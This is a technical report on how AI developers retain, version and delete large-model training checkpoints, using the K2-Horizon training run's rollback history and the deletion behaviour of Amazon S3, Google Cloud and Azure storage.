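# Keeping and deleting frontier model checkpoints: retention, versioning and proof of deletion

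## What a checkpoint is and what deleting one means

Training a large AI model takes weeks or months on thousands of processors, and some of that hardware will fail before the run ends. The training software therefore saves the model's state at regular intervals, so that engineers can resume from a saved state after a crash instead of starting over. Each saved state is called a checkpoint. Engineers also test checkpoints to track the model's progress, and sometimes train one further in a new direction.

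A checkpoint is also a copy of the model, so a thief who takes one doesn't need to break into the system where the finished model runs. Developers therefore have a reason to delete checkpoints they no longer need. Deletion is difficult because storage engineers design systems to preserve data through accidents, and the safeguards that reverse an accidental deletion can usually reverse a deliberate one too.

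### Weights and optimizer state

The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. To run the model, a computer turns text into numbers, combines those numbers with the weights layer by layer, and produces a prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). This calculation doesn't use the training data or any record of the training, so anyone who has the weights, knows the architecture (the plan of how the layers fit together) and has enough hardware can run the model.

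Training needs more. Most large runs use an optimizer called Adam, or its variant AdamW, to decide how far to move each weight at each step. For every weight, the optimizer keeps two running averages. One follows the gradient *g*, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error, and the other follows its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The optimizer then moves the weight by an amount roughly proportional to m/√v, so the weight moves a full step when its gradient keeps pointing the same way and a small one when its gradient fluctuates. These two averages, the moments, make up most of the optimizer state, which is the extra data needed to resume a run where it stopped but not to use the model. A checkpoint usually also records the step number and the position in the training data, which take up almost no space.

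The largest model in K2-Horizon, a family of six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has 379.167 billion parameters (individual weights). At 2 bytes each, the final weights take up 758 GB, the size given in *K2-Horizon* (2026). During training, the university's K2 Team kept a more precise "master" copy of the weights at 32 bits, or 4 bytes, each. The team did not state the precision of the two moments. If those were also 32-bit numbers, which is common, a checkpoint that can resume training takes 12 bytes per parameter, or about 4.5 TB.

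| What the copy holds | Bytes per parameter | Size for the flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.5 | 190 GB |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 758 GB |
| Master weights at 32 bits | 4 | 1.5 TB |
| Master weights and two 32-bit moments | 12 | 4.5 TB |

The optimizer state is less valuable than its size suggests. The flagship's main training had two phases, and the team discarded the optimizer state before the second. They then raised the learning rate (the overall size of the steps) gradually over 1,000 steps while the optimizer built up new averages. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the old averages reached back only about 10 and 20 steps. The training error rose from an average of 0.88 at the end of the first phase to 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the second, but the team changed the training data at the same moment, so the rise can't be attributed entirely to the discarded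 state. Deleting everything in a checkpoint except its 16-bit weights therefore saves five-sixths of the space but still leaves a thief with nearly everything of value.

### Why developers keep checkpoints

The most urgent reason to keep old checkpoints is rollback, which means resuming from a checkpoint before the latest one when training has gone wrong. Developers also need a common starting point for ablations, which are experiments that change one ingredient and compare the results. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its flagship from a single checkpoint and then merged them. Researchers who study training dynamics want a series of checkpoints to see when an ability appears, and an auditor might use the same series to find out when an unwanted behavior began. A court may require a company to keep material that could be evidence. A developer may also want to preserve a retired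 model for the model's own sake.

Rollback requires complete, recent checkpoints, which are useful only for a short time. An auditor or a historian may want a checkpoint years later but can work with the weights alone. The K2 Team accordingly saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and kept only a subset for the long term. Closed laboratories may not do the same, because the K2 Team publishes intermediate checkpoints as a matter of principle. A company that sells access to a secret model has the same need for rollback, but it has much less reason to keep a series of checkpoints for outside researchers and far more to lose from a theft.

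### Three meanings of "delete"

A file system keeps a record that links each file's name to the places on the disk where its contents are stored. Ordinary deletion removes that link and marks the space as free, but the contents remain until something else overwrites them. Deleting a 4.5 TB checkpoint can therefore take seconds, even though writing it took much longer. Until the contents are overwritten, someone with access to the disk and the right tools may be able to read them. Storage that keeps old versions of files may not even free the space.

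If the checkpoint is encrypted, a developer can instead make it unreadable by destroying every copy of the key. Engineers call this cryptographic erasure. It works even on forgotten copies, provided they all depend on the same key. It fails if a copy of the key survives or if someone has saved a decrypted copy of the weights.

The most physical option is to overwrite or shred the whole drive or tape. Done properly, this removes the checkpoint from that device, but copies on other devices remain. Many developers cannot do this, because a company that rents cloud storage does not know which drives hold its checkpoints, and those drives may also hold other customers' data. Overwriting a single file is a poor substitute, since a solid-state drive often writes the new data to different memory cells and leaves the old data in place for a while.

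When an engineer reports that a checkpoint is gone, it is worth asking which of these has happened. Usually somebody has removed a name.

### The last recoverable copy

A recoverable copy is any copy from which someone with the right access or keys could restore the weights, even if doing so is inconvenient. This includes a backup tape in a warehouse and a deleted file that an administrator can bring back.

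Suppose a developer removes a checkpoint from its computing cluster on 1 March. An automatic job had already copied it to a cloud service, where the developer deletes it on the same day, but the service keeps deleted files restorable for 30 days. The cluster also has a backup from 28 February that will last a year. The log says 1 March, the cloud copy lasts until the end of the month, and anyone with access to the backups can restore the weights until the following February. If copy *i* stops being recoverable at time tᵢ, the real deletion date is

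T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

and the earlier dates make no difference to whether the weights still exist. The difficulty in practice lies with *n*. A developer can look up the expiry date of a backup it knows about, but it cannot put a date on a copy that is missing from its list. Such copies come about easily. The K2 Team, for instance, ran a scheduled job that copied completed checkpoints from the cluster to Amazon S3, a cloud storage service. That is sensible protection against losing the cluster, and it also means that clearing a checkpoint from the cluster leaves another copy behind unless someone arranges for both to go.

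Some files are hard to classify. Developers often compress a model's weights to fewer bits so that it costs less to run, and *K2-Horizon* lists 23 such builds across the six models. Nobody can restore the exact original weights from a 4-bit build, but the build is a working model, so anyone worried about theft should count it. Averaged checkpoints are also hard to classify. Before the next stage of training, the K2 Team averaged four of the flagship's checkpoints, spaced 1,500 steps apart. If those four were deleted, the average would still hold what the model had learned.

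### Why an old copy is worth stealing

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the standard work on the theft of model weights, describes how a thief would also need the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND, an American research organization, put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

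The same holds for a checkpoint from the middle of a run, which can be close to the finished model. By step 50,000 of the second phase, the flagship had completed about 58% of its main training and its error was 1.01. After another 190,000 steps, its error averaged 0.98 over the last 1,000 steps. Small differences in error can mean real differences in ability, and the earlier checkpoint would also lack the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. A thief could do some of that later training. The main training accounts for most of the computing, while the final stage took the K2 Team 13.3 days on its own cluster, with data that a thief would have to find or make.

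An unfinished copy even has an advantage for someone who wants to misuse it. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a cross-industry group that works on defending AI laboratories against hostile states. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that whoever steals a model can strip out the safety training its developer added before release. A thief with a checkpoint from before that stage would not need to. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observed in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them. A series of checkpoints would presumably reveal more than a single one, because it shows how the weights changed during training.

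An old checkpoint can still be worth stealing after its commercial value has faded. If a model could help someone plan a serious cyberattack when it was trained, the same weights can do so two years later, however much rival models have improved. The argument for protecting old copies no longer applies once the developer publishes the weights, as the K2 Team has done, and RAND excludes such models from its study for that reason.

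### What RAND recommends about extra copies

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. One is through an additional, less secure copy. Sometimes people make the copy on purpose, as a backup or for a research team, and the security staff either do not know about it or have not protected it well. Other copies remain by accident, such as "training checkpoints and other files left over from training" or a researcher's temporary copy that is no longer needed. According to RAND, an attacker can use such a copy to get around otherwise comprehensive security.

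The evidence for this comes from analogous cases, none of which involves model weights. RAND cites a stolen laptop with the records of 17.5 million American veterans and service members, database backups that Uber kept in a less secure environment, discarded hard drives that still held data, and a USB stick with security plans that a Heathrow Airport employee dropped in the street. These cases show that careful organizations lose track of copies, and a checkpoint is no easier to track than a database backup.

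The remedies belong to a scale of five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. At SL2, the developer keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops, and either prevents unauthorized copies or regularly searches the network for them. RAND considers gathering all copies into a few monitored systems a precondition for many other protections. At SL3, the weights are kept in a small number of centrally managed places, no more than 20 people can copy them, and each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. The experts largely agreed about SL2 but disagreed about the details of SL3.

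Another SL3 measure, limiting how fast data can leave a server, protects only the copies on that server. RAND suggests that researchers could work freely with weights on a server that releases very little data, for example 400 KB an hour. It also advises developers to assume that a thief will take a 4-bit version, because such versions still perform decently. For a model the size of the K2-Horizon flagship, that version would be 190 GB and would take about 54 years to copy at that rate. If a forgotten checkpoint of the same model sits on an ordinary file server with a 10-gigabit connection, a thief could copy its full 16-bit weights in about ten minutes. RAND also warns that a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities in models of the flagship's type, which divide much of their work among separate "expert" components.

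These rules fit checkpoints imperfectly. An executive can't approve each file when the training software writes one every 250 steps, so the approval has to cover the job that writes the files, the place where they are stored and any other job that copies them. RAND also gives far more attention to who may make a copy than to when a copy should be deleted, so a developer could follow its storage advice closely and still accumulate years of well-guarded checkpoints.

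RAND says its levels are guidance, not a compliance regime. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) later examined how a government or an industry body might enforce security standards, with options that include audits and in-person inspections. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 study, lists the less secure copy as a threat again in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national security programme. It is hard to establish how far companies have acted on the advice. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 or working towards SL3, but stressed that this was her own assessment and that no company had stated it publicly. She said in the same talk that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' laptops, which SL2 forbids.

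## A 2026 training run: how far back rollbacks reach and which checkpoints are kept

The K2 Team logged the loss (the model's training error) at every step of the K2-Horizon flagship's run, including steps it later threw away. Few developers publish such a record, and readers can use it to work out how many old checkpoints the run needed. Pre-training, the main part of training, took 210,000 steps in phase 1 and 240,000 in phase 2, with about 34 million tokens of text per step.

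### Saving, restarting and rolling back

The run saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, so a crash lost at most 0.06% of the main training. The processors each saved their own piece of the model in parallel, so a checkpoint on disk is a collection of pieces rather than one large file.

Saving more often would lose less work in a crash, but each save takes time. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by Ant Group's Ling Team, which trained a 290-billion-parameter model, gives timings for 512 processors. Saving a checkpoint took 240 seconds on GPFS, a common file system for large clusters, and 90 seconds on a storage system the team built itself.

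The K2 Team expected hardware to fail at the scale of the flagship's run and treated automatic restarts as routine. It distinguished restarts, which resume from the latest checkpoint, from rollbacks. In its figures, the team counted any rewind of more than 250 steps as a rollback, whether software or an engineer triggered it.

To limit storage, the team rotated out older checkpoints but kept milestone checkpoints, usually one every 5,000 steps, for evaluation. The scheduled copies in Amazon S3 were in addition to the checkpoints on the cluster. *K2-Horizon* does not give the length of the rotation window, but the window must have been at least as long as the furthest rollback, because the team could not have rolled back to a checkpoint it no longer had.

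### How the team finds a loss spike

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training error. Most spikes pass within a few steps, but some ruin the run unless someone intervenes. To tell them apart, the team had a monitoring program check the last 35 minutes of losses every 30 minutes for 10 consecutive steps in which every loss exceeded 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2. The first condition excludes isolated bad steps, and the second excludes a loss that is slightly high but stable. A looser test, with 5 steps and thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, only sent the engineers a notification.

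When the stricter test found a spike, the program relaunched the run from the last checkpoint at or before the first flagged step. The rule comes from *K2-V2* (2025), the same team's report on an earlier model with 70 billion parameters. If *I* is the number of steps between checkpoints, the run goes back to

t_rollback = ⌊t_spike / I⌋ × I

where the brackets mean rounding down. With *I* = 250, a spike at step 199,555 sends the run back to step 199,500.

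These thresholds are fixed loss values, so they suit only one part of a run. Late in phase 1, the flagship's loss averaged 0.88, well below a threshold of 0.97. Phase 2 used different data, and its loss still averaged 0.98 at the end, so ordinary steps would have exceeded that threshold. The team acknowledges that the thresholds need retuning whenever the range of the loss shifts.

To count spikes across all six models afterwards, the team used a measure that adapts to the run, also taken from K2-V2. It compares each loss yₜ with the median mₜ of the losses in a window of recent steps covering 1% of the run:

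MADₜ = median of |yₛ − mₛ| over the steps *s* in the window

zₜ = (yₜ − mₜ) / (1.4826 × MADₜ)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how far the loss typically is from its median. The factor 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the noise follows a bell curve. Medians work better than averages here because one large spike would distort an average. A spike episode starts when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

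At one step in phase 1, for example, the loss jumped from a baseline of 0.89 to 1.07, a z of about 15. A typical fluctuation was therefore about 0.18/15 = 0.012, and any loss above roughly 0.95 at that point would have counted as a spike. The monitoring program would not have acted on this spike, because it lasted a single step and never reached 1.2, and training continued unaffected.

The team checked whether the size of the gradient could be used to predict a spike, and found a clear rise only in the last ten steps before it, which may be part of the spike itself. Developers therefore can't rely on saving a checkpoint just before a spike, and have to keep a series of recent ones without knowing which they will need.

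### How far back the rollbacks went

The team rolled the flagship back 40 times, 29 in phase 1 and 11 in phase 2. Thirty-five of these rollbacks followed a spike. The deepest rewound the run by 4,217 steps.

One spike began at step 84,114. The loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still too high when the team stopped the run at step 84,547. Two scheduled saves, at steps 84,250 and 84,500, fell after the spike began, so the newest checkpoints would have captured a model already affected by it. The team went back to step 82,000, and the second attempt passed through the same steps without a spike.

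Later in phase 1, resuming from a checkpoint that looked healthy did not stop a loss spike from recurring. Around step 199,555 the loss rose to about 18, roughly twenty times its usual level, and training resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500. The run resumed ten times. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and in five of them the loss spiked within the next few steps. The team then rolled back to step 196,000, and training got past the point where the spikes had occurred.

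More spikes followed near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run resumed more than forty times from the checkpoint at step 200,500, but it got past the spikes only after a rollback to step 200,000. The team deliberately set no limit on how many times the monitoring program can retry the same checkpoint, because repeated failures at one step are a sign that an engineer should step in and decide how far back to go.

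The loss at step 199,500 was normal, so nobody could have identified that checkpoint as bad from its loss. A developer who kept only milestones and the latest one to three checkpoints would have had to roll back to the last milestone.

The size of the window follows from the depth of the rollbacks. To rewind *d* steps, a developer needs the checkpoint at the destination and has also accumulated every checkpoint saved since, which makes

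n = ⌊d / I⌋ + 1

checkpoints in all. With *I* = 250, the K2-Horizon runs needed the following.

| Run | Steps | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) | Checkpoints in the window | Share of the run or phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 3 | 6,005 | 25 | 1.0% |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 1 | 453 | 2 | 0.04% |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 43 | 22,124 | 89 | 2.0% |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 13 | 2,747 | 11 | 0.2% |
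| 36B | 1,100,000 | 5 | 2,072 | 9 | 0.2% |
| Flagship, phase 1 | 210,000 | 29 | 4,217 | 17 | 2.0% |
| Flagship, phase 2 | 240,000 | 11 | 3,761 | 16 | 1.6% |

The two most troubled runs, the flagship's phase 1 and the 7B model, both needed rollbacks of about 2% of their length. I wouldn't treat this as a general rule, because it comes from six models built by one team. The team could only roll back to checkpoints it still had, so the figures partly reflect its retention policy. Still, 2% is a reasonable starting point for a developer with no rollback history of its own. At 12 bytes per parameter, the 7B model's 89 checkpoints take up only about 9.6 TB, roughly the size of two flagship checkpoints.

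Shortening the window after the early, unstable part of training would have suited K2-V2, where the vast majority of spikes fell in the first 40% of training, and the 0.9B model, where 91% did. In the other K2-Horizon runs the share was between 43% and 67%, so many spikes came later. The K2 Team suspects that the learning rate explains the difference. It fell gradually over the K2-V2 and 0.9B runs but stayed at its peak throughout the others.

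After the main training, the flagship went through 57,000 steps of mid-training, a stage with more carefully chosen data and longer documents. The learning rate did come down in this stage. The run restarted 30 times but rolled back only three times, by at most 1,249 steps, so a window of five checkpoints would have been enough to cover them.

### Is the data to blame?

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind Google's PaLM and Meta's OPT-175B, two large models from 2022, dealt with spikes by measures such as returning to earlier checkpoints and skipping data near the spike. The spike did not recur when the PaLM team replayed the same batches from a different checkpoint, so the data could not have been the whole cause. If bad batches alone caused spikes, developers could skip them and would have less need of old checkpoints.

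Chen and colleagues tested batch skipping directly. They trained small models at very high learning rates to provoke spikes, and whenever a batch produced a loss more than seven standard deviations above the recent average, they skipped it and restored an earlier optimizer state. The instability soon came back, even when they restored the state from one step further back. They concluded that the problem is in the model's weights and optimizer state, and that skipping a batch only postpones the next spike.

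The flagship's training near step 199,555 fits this account. Restarting from step 199,500 usually led to a spike within about 40 steps, but restarting from step 196,000 did not. A likely explanation is that large training runs never repeat exactly. Tiny numerical differences have little time to build up over 40 steps, but over 3,500 steps they can leave the model slightly different from the one in the original run.

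The researchers acknowledge that their experiments have limits. Their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, and they provoked the fast spikes with learning rates around 0.1, compared with 0.00014 for the flagship. They also found that a small architectural change, already included in many recent models, largely prevented these spikes.

A slower kind of failure in the same experiments matters more for how long to keep checkpoints. In what Chen and colleagues call a "time-bomb spike", the model trains normally for most of the run, then its loss starts to rise and never recovers. They traced this to the model's last layer, whose raw outputs drift towards extreme values over a long stretch of training. Eventually the rounding errors in that layer grow rapidly, and the loss rises soon afterwards. In their experiments, using either more precise arithmetic or a different optimizer for that layer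 prevented the failure. They did not test how far a developer would have to roll back, but a window covering 2% of the run could easily contain only checkpoints in which the drift was already well advanced. Keeping milestones from earlier in the run is the obvious safeguard.

Rolling back for every spike would also throw away work unnecessarily. The K2-V2 team therefore made its automatic system react to a spike's width as well as its height. The system rolled back only for wide spikes, where the loss stayed high throughout the window, and left narrow ones to correct themselves. The flagship's 10-step test applies the same rule. Half of the spikes that remained in the final history of the flagship's phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer.

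### Runs with hardly any spikes

Some recent runs have been much more stable. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model that uses 11 billion of its parameters for each token. Its unsmoothed plot of the loss at every step shows a single isolated spike. The developers credit close monitoring of the optimizer and of the model's separate expert components, which helped them correct recurring problems.

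A team may have rolled back a run even if its curve is smooth, because the steps abandoned in a rollback usually disappear from the published history. In the flagship's phase 1, 184 of the 267 spike episodes happened on branches that the team later discarded. The final history shows only the other 83, which makes the run look far more stable than it was. The 3.7B model had the least disturbed run in the K2-Horizon family, with one rollback of 453 steps in 1.1 million.

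Even a developer who expects a stable run would need some recent checkpoints, since hardware fails no matter how well the model is learning. Better stability mostly shortens the rolling window and doesn't reduce the number of milestone checkpoints, which developers keep for other reasons.

### Keeping 1,800 checkpoints or 90

Saving a checkpoint every 250 steps over 450,000 steps produces 1,800 checkpoints. A complete flagship checkpoint is estimated at about 4.5 TB, so keeping them all would take about 8.2 petabytes (PB). Keeping one milestone checkpoint every 5,000 steps would leave 90.

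| What the developer keeps | Checkpoints | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Every checkpoint, with optimizer state | 1,800 | 8.2 PB |
| Milestones, with optimizer state | 90 | 0.41 PB |
| Milestones, 16-bit weights only | 90 | 68 TB |
| Rolling window, with optimizer state | 17 | 77 TB |

A developer who kept full checkpoints in the rolling window but only the weights of the milestones would need about 145 TB, less than 2% of the space for all 1,800 checkpoints. These totals leave out mid-training, which would add 228 checkpoints and about 1 PB if the team had kept every one. They also leave out checkpoints from abandoned branches and count only one copy of each checkpoint, so a second copy in S3 would double the storage needed.

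Saving the 77 TB as well, by relying on only the latest checkpoint and the milestones, would have meant repeating much more training. If the destinations of the flagship's 40 rollbacks were spread evenly between milestones, going back to the previous milestone each time would have meant repeating an extra 2,375 steps on average, or 95,000 steps in total. That is more than a fifth of the main training. Storing 77 TB is very cheap compared with that much computing, so nobody should expect developers to give up rolling checkpoints for the sake of security, but they can delete them promptly.

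*Every FLOP Counts*, from the Ling Team, also describes datasets and checkpoint backups that can reach petabyte scale. The team trained on several kinds of processor in clusters in different places, and built a tool to keep datasets and frequently changing checkpoint files synchronized between them. Synchronizing the files makes it easy to move a run to whichever cluster has free processors, but it also gives the developer more places to search when it wants to delete a checkpoint.

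Keeping only the weights of milestone checkpoints does little to protect against theft, because a thief needs almost nothing else. Cutting the number of copies from 1,800 to 90 does help, mainly because 90 are few enough to list, keep in one well-guarded place and assign to someone responsible for deleting them.

### What else the checkpoints are for

Holding the learning rate at its peak created another need for checkpoints. The large steps this produces help a model learn quickly but keep it moving around a good solution without settling. The usual fix is to shrink the steps towards the end. For every model except the 0.9B, the K2 Team instead averaged the weights of several late checkpoints, which partly cancelled their random deviations, and began mid-training from the result.

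For the flagship, the team averaged the checkpoints at steps 235,500, 237,000, 238,500 and 240,000 of phase 2. Only the last is a milestone, since milestones are 5,000 steps apart. The four span 4,500 steps, while the deepest rollback was 4,217, so a rotation that deleted non-milestone checkpoints after 17 checkpoints would have removed the first of the four before the last was saved. The team needed a slightly longer window, or an exception for the checkpoints it planned to average. For the 32B and 36B models, it averaged six checkpoints spaced 5,000 steps apart, all of them milestones. Averaging needs no optimizer state, and once the team has checked the result, it no longer needs to keep the originals for this purpose.

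Milestones also let a team test the model as it develops, which is useful because the loss alone can be misleading. About 20,000 steps into the 3.7B model's mid-training, its score fell by roughly 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and by 15 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The loss showed nothing unusual, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested. If the low-scoring checkpoint had been the only one kept from that period, it would have been a very unrepresentative copy of the model. This is a good reason to keep several milestones from each stage, at least until the evaluations are finished.

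Experiments need a shared starting point, as the flagship's five specialist versions did. When the team trained coding specialists for its smaller models, it found that starting from a checkpoint already trained on mathematics worked better than starting from the end of mid-training. It could compare the two only because it still had both checkpoints.

Other experiments begin in the middle of a run. *COPUS* (Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing the batch size, the amount of data the model processes in each step. Engineers launch several short training runs from one checkpoint, each with a different batch size, and pick the largest that keeps up with the smaller ones. They repeat this at each point where they want a measurement. These runs should start with the optimizer state intact, because rebuilding it would disturb the comparison. Once the experiment ends,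 engineers no longer need the starting checkpoint for it, but every short run can leave its own checkpoints, which are easy to forget because they belong to no official model.

The K2 Team released the largest permanent collection so that outside researchers can study how abilities develop and reproduce the work. It contains 380 checkpoints from the six models, 68 of them from the flagship. If each checkpoint takes as much space as its model's final weights, the collection comes to about 64 TB, and the flagship accounts for four-fifths of that. The 68 flagship checkpoints cover every stage of its training but are fewer than the 90 milestones that the 5,000-step rule implies for the main training alone, so the team evidently found a selection sufficient.

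### What closed laboratories might do differently

Companies that keep their weights secret rarely describe how far they roll back training or which checkpoints they keep. The K2 Team complains that developers seldom release their models' intermediate states, and it called the details of leading models' development "black boxes" in *K2-V2*. The team's own record is therefore some of the best evidence available, though its incentives are unusual because it publishes its checkpoints.

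Where no rule forces deletion, I think a closed laboratory is more likely to keep more checkpoints than fewer. Storage costs little compared with training, people across a company's many research groups might want an old checkpoint, and outsiders won't see an untidy collection. The laboratory might still keep fewer, since each checkpoint is a liability, and there is no public data to settle the question.

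The technical needs probably carry over better than the habits, but rollback depth is hard to predict even within one team. The 3.7B and 7B models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens in a different order, with the same batch size and nearly the same recipe. The team rolled one back once, by 453 steps, and the other 43 times, by up to 22,124 steps. A laboratory deciding how long to keep its rolling checkpoints should start with its own logs, including those from branches it discarded.

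## Deleting a checkpoint from a versioned and replicated cloud bucket

Suppose a laboratory wants to delete a 4.5 TB checkpoint, the size of the K2-Horizon flagship's with optimizer state included, and a scheduled job like the K2 Team's has already copied it to Amazon S3. S3 is an object store, which holds whole files, called objects, in named containers called buckets. In this example the checkpoint is split into 512 files, or shards, of about 9 GB each, and an engineer has to delete every copy of every shard.

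### An ordinary delete

The owner of a bucket can switch on versioning, which makes S3 keep the earlier contents of an object when someone overwrites or deletes it. If versioning is on and the engineer deletes the 512 shards in the usual way, S3 keeps each shard as a noncurrent version and adds a delete marker, a placeholder that becomes the object's current version.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs S3. Its *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* says that S3 behaves as though the object were deleted "even though it has not been erased". A program that asks for a shard gets a 404 (file not found) error, and an ordinary listing of the bucket looks empty. All 4.5 TB are still there, and AWS charges the normal rate for them. According to AWS's *Managing delete markers*, removing an object's marker is enough to undelete it. Restoring the whole checkpoint would take 512 small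 requests and no copying.

Overwriting also leaves old versions behind. Some training software saves each new checkpoint under the same name, such as "latest". If a developer did that in a versioned bucket throughout the flagship's phase 1, with a save every 250 steps, the bucket would hold 840 checkpoints, or about 3.8 PB, while appearing to hold only one.

Once versioning is enabled on a bucket, S3 can suspend it but not switch it off, and suspending it doesn't remove the versions already stored. AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets* explains that an ordinary delete in a suspended bucket removes only an object whose version ID is "null", the ID S3 gives to objects it stores without versioning.

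### Deleting every version

Each version has its own ID, and a delete request that includes the ID permanently removes that version. The customer can't get it back, but the provider erases its disks in a separate process. AWS gives a short Python example that deletes every version of an object, and the engineer could run it on each of the 512 shards.

A script that deletes only the newest version of each shard can restore data the engineer wants to remove. After an ordinary delete, the newest version is the delete marker, so deleting it by ID brings the shard back. If someone has overwritten the shard, deleting the newest version makes the previous one current again.

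Developers can automate deletion with S3 lifecycle rules, which act on objects once they reach a certain age. AWS's *Lifecycle configuration elements* describes an Expiration action for current versions and a NoncurrentVersionExpiration action for noncurrent ones. In a versioned bucket, Expiration only adds a delete marker to an object that doesn't already have one, while NoncurrentVersionExpiration permanently removes data. If a developer's only rule is "expire checkpoints after 14 days", old checkpoints will disappear from the ordinary object listing, but their data will remain and the bucket will keep growing as new checkpoints are added.

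If someone deletes or overwrites an object at time t and the rule allows *d* days, S3 schedules the removal for

t_removal = ⌈t + d⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to the next midnight in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). AWS gives the example of a photo deleted at 11:30 on 2 January with a five-day rule. S3 removes it at the start of 8 January, so the owner has slightly more than five days to change their mind. The clock starts when the version becomes noncurrent, however old the file was by then.

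The same action has an optional setting that keeps a chosen number of noncurrent versions, between 1 and 100, regardless of age. This is useful for documents that people edit often, but it can prevent the deletion of a checkpoint that the training software wrote once under a unique name. If the rule keeps one noncurrent version, S3 will keep the deleted shard, because it is the only noncurrent version under that name, until someone deletes it manually or changes the rule.

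A rule can also miss copies of a checkpoint, because a developer can limit it to objects with certain tags, sizes or name prefixes. For example, a rule for names that begin with "checkpoints/" does not apply to a researcher's copy under "experiments/".

Once S3 has removed all noncurrent versions of a shard, only the delete marker remains, which AWS calls an expired object delete marker. It contains no weights, and another lifecycle action can remove it. Until then it is useful evidence, because a full version listing that shows only delete markers means the bucket no longer holds those shards as objects.

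### Fragments of unfinished uploads

That listing would still miss the parts of unfinished uploads. Programs usually upload a large file in parts, and S3 joins them when the program reports that it has sent them all. If the program crashes first, AWS keeps the parts and charges for them until someone completes or cancels the upload.

Suppose the copying job crashes when each of the 512 shards is 90% uploaded. The job restarts, sends everything again and succeeds, so nobody has a reason to look for the first attempt, but about 4.1 TB of its parts stay in the bucket. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company whose storage accepts S3 commands, warns that unfinished uploads do not appear in normal object listings. Nobody can read the parts as ordinary files, but someone with the right permissions could have S3 complete each upload from the parts that arrived, and would then have most of the model.

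Rules that expire objects do not affect the parts of an unfinished multipart upload, because S3 never made an object from them. A developer needs a separate rule that cancels old uploads. AWS's *Configuring a bucket lifecycle configuration to delete incomplete multipart uploads* uses seven days as its example. The rule also covers uploads that began before the developer created it. A checkpoint upload that is unfinished after a week has almost certainly failed, so there is little reason not to have such a rule.

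### Which deletions reach the replica

Many companies have S3 automatically copy new objects to a second bucket, often in another part of the world, so that a regional failure doesn't destroy their data. This is called cross-region replication, and AWS requires versioning on both buckets for it. S3 mostly doesn't copy deletions to the second bucket. The details below come from AWS's *What does Amazon S3 replicate?* and apply to replication rules in the current format.

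| Event in the first bucket | Effect on the replica |
|---|---|
| Someone uploads a new object | S3 copies it |
| Someone deletes an object without giving a version ID | None by default; with an optional setting, S3 adds a delete marker and keeps the data |
| Someone deletes a version by its ID | None |
| A lifecycle rule adds a delete marker | None |
| A lifecycle rule removes a noncurrent version | None |
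| Someone changes the lifecycle rules | None |

No event in the first bucket removes data from the second; at most, it adds a marker there. AWS designed it this way so that an intruder who gains control of the first bucket can't erase both copies. The owner of the data therefore has to delete everything in each bucket separately.

AWS's *Amazon S3 Replication adds support for replicating delete markers* (2020) introduced the optional setting for companies that run the same service in two places and want both to show the same files. The setting is not available for rules that select objects by tag, and according to AWS's *Replicating delete markers between buckets*, it never copies markers created by lifecycle rules. Replication rules in an older format copy the markers from people's deletions by default, so two buckets that look alike can behave differently if one was set up years earlier.

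### Google's and Microsoft's versions

Google Cloud Storage also has versioning, but its most important protection here is soft delete, which keeps deleted data restorable for a fixed period. Soft delete is on by default for every new bucket, with a period of seven days. The bucket's owner can choose any period from 7 to 90 days, or set it to zero to switch soft delete off. During this period, nobody can read a deleted shard, but anyone with the right permission can restore it.

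Google's soft delete is unusually hard to bypass. Nobody can permanently delete a shard while it is soft-deleted, lifecycle rules don't affect it, and changing the retention period affects only later deletions. Restoring a shard and deleting it again doesn't help either, because Google restores it by making a new copy and keeps the soft-deleted one until its retention period ends. An engineer who wants immediate deletion has to turn off soft delete before deleting the shard. Google Cloud's *Set and manage soft delete policies* names the Storage Admin role as the one that can do this.

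A developer may have soft delete enabled without having chosen it. Instaclustr, which runs databases for its customers, reported that Google turned the feature on for all existing buckets at launch. Instaclustr turned it off because it already kept deleted data restorable for seven days by other means and would have had to pay for the second safeguard.

Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage offers soft delete with a retention period of 1 to 365 days. Soft delete is on by default for storage accounts created through the Azure website and off for those created with Microsoft's command-line tools, which large engineering teams are likely to use. Microsoft's *Choosing between blob soft delete and blob versioning* lists both features as off by default and doesn't mention the website's different setting. A developer should check the setting of each account instead of relying on Microsoft's documentation.

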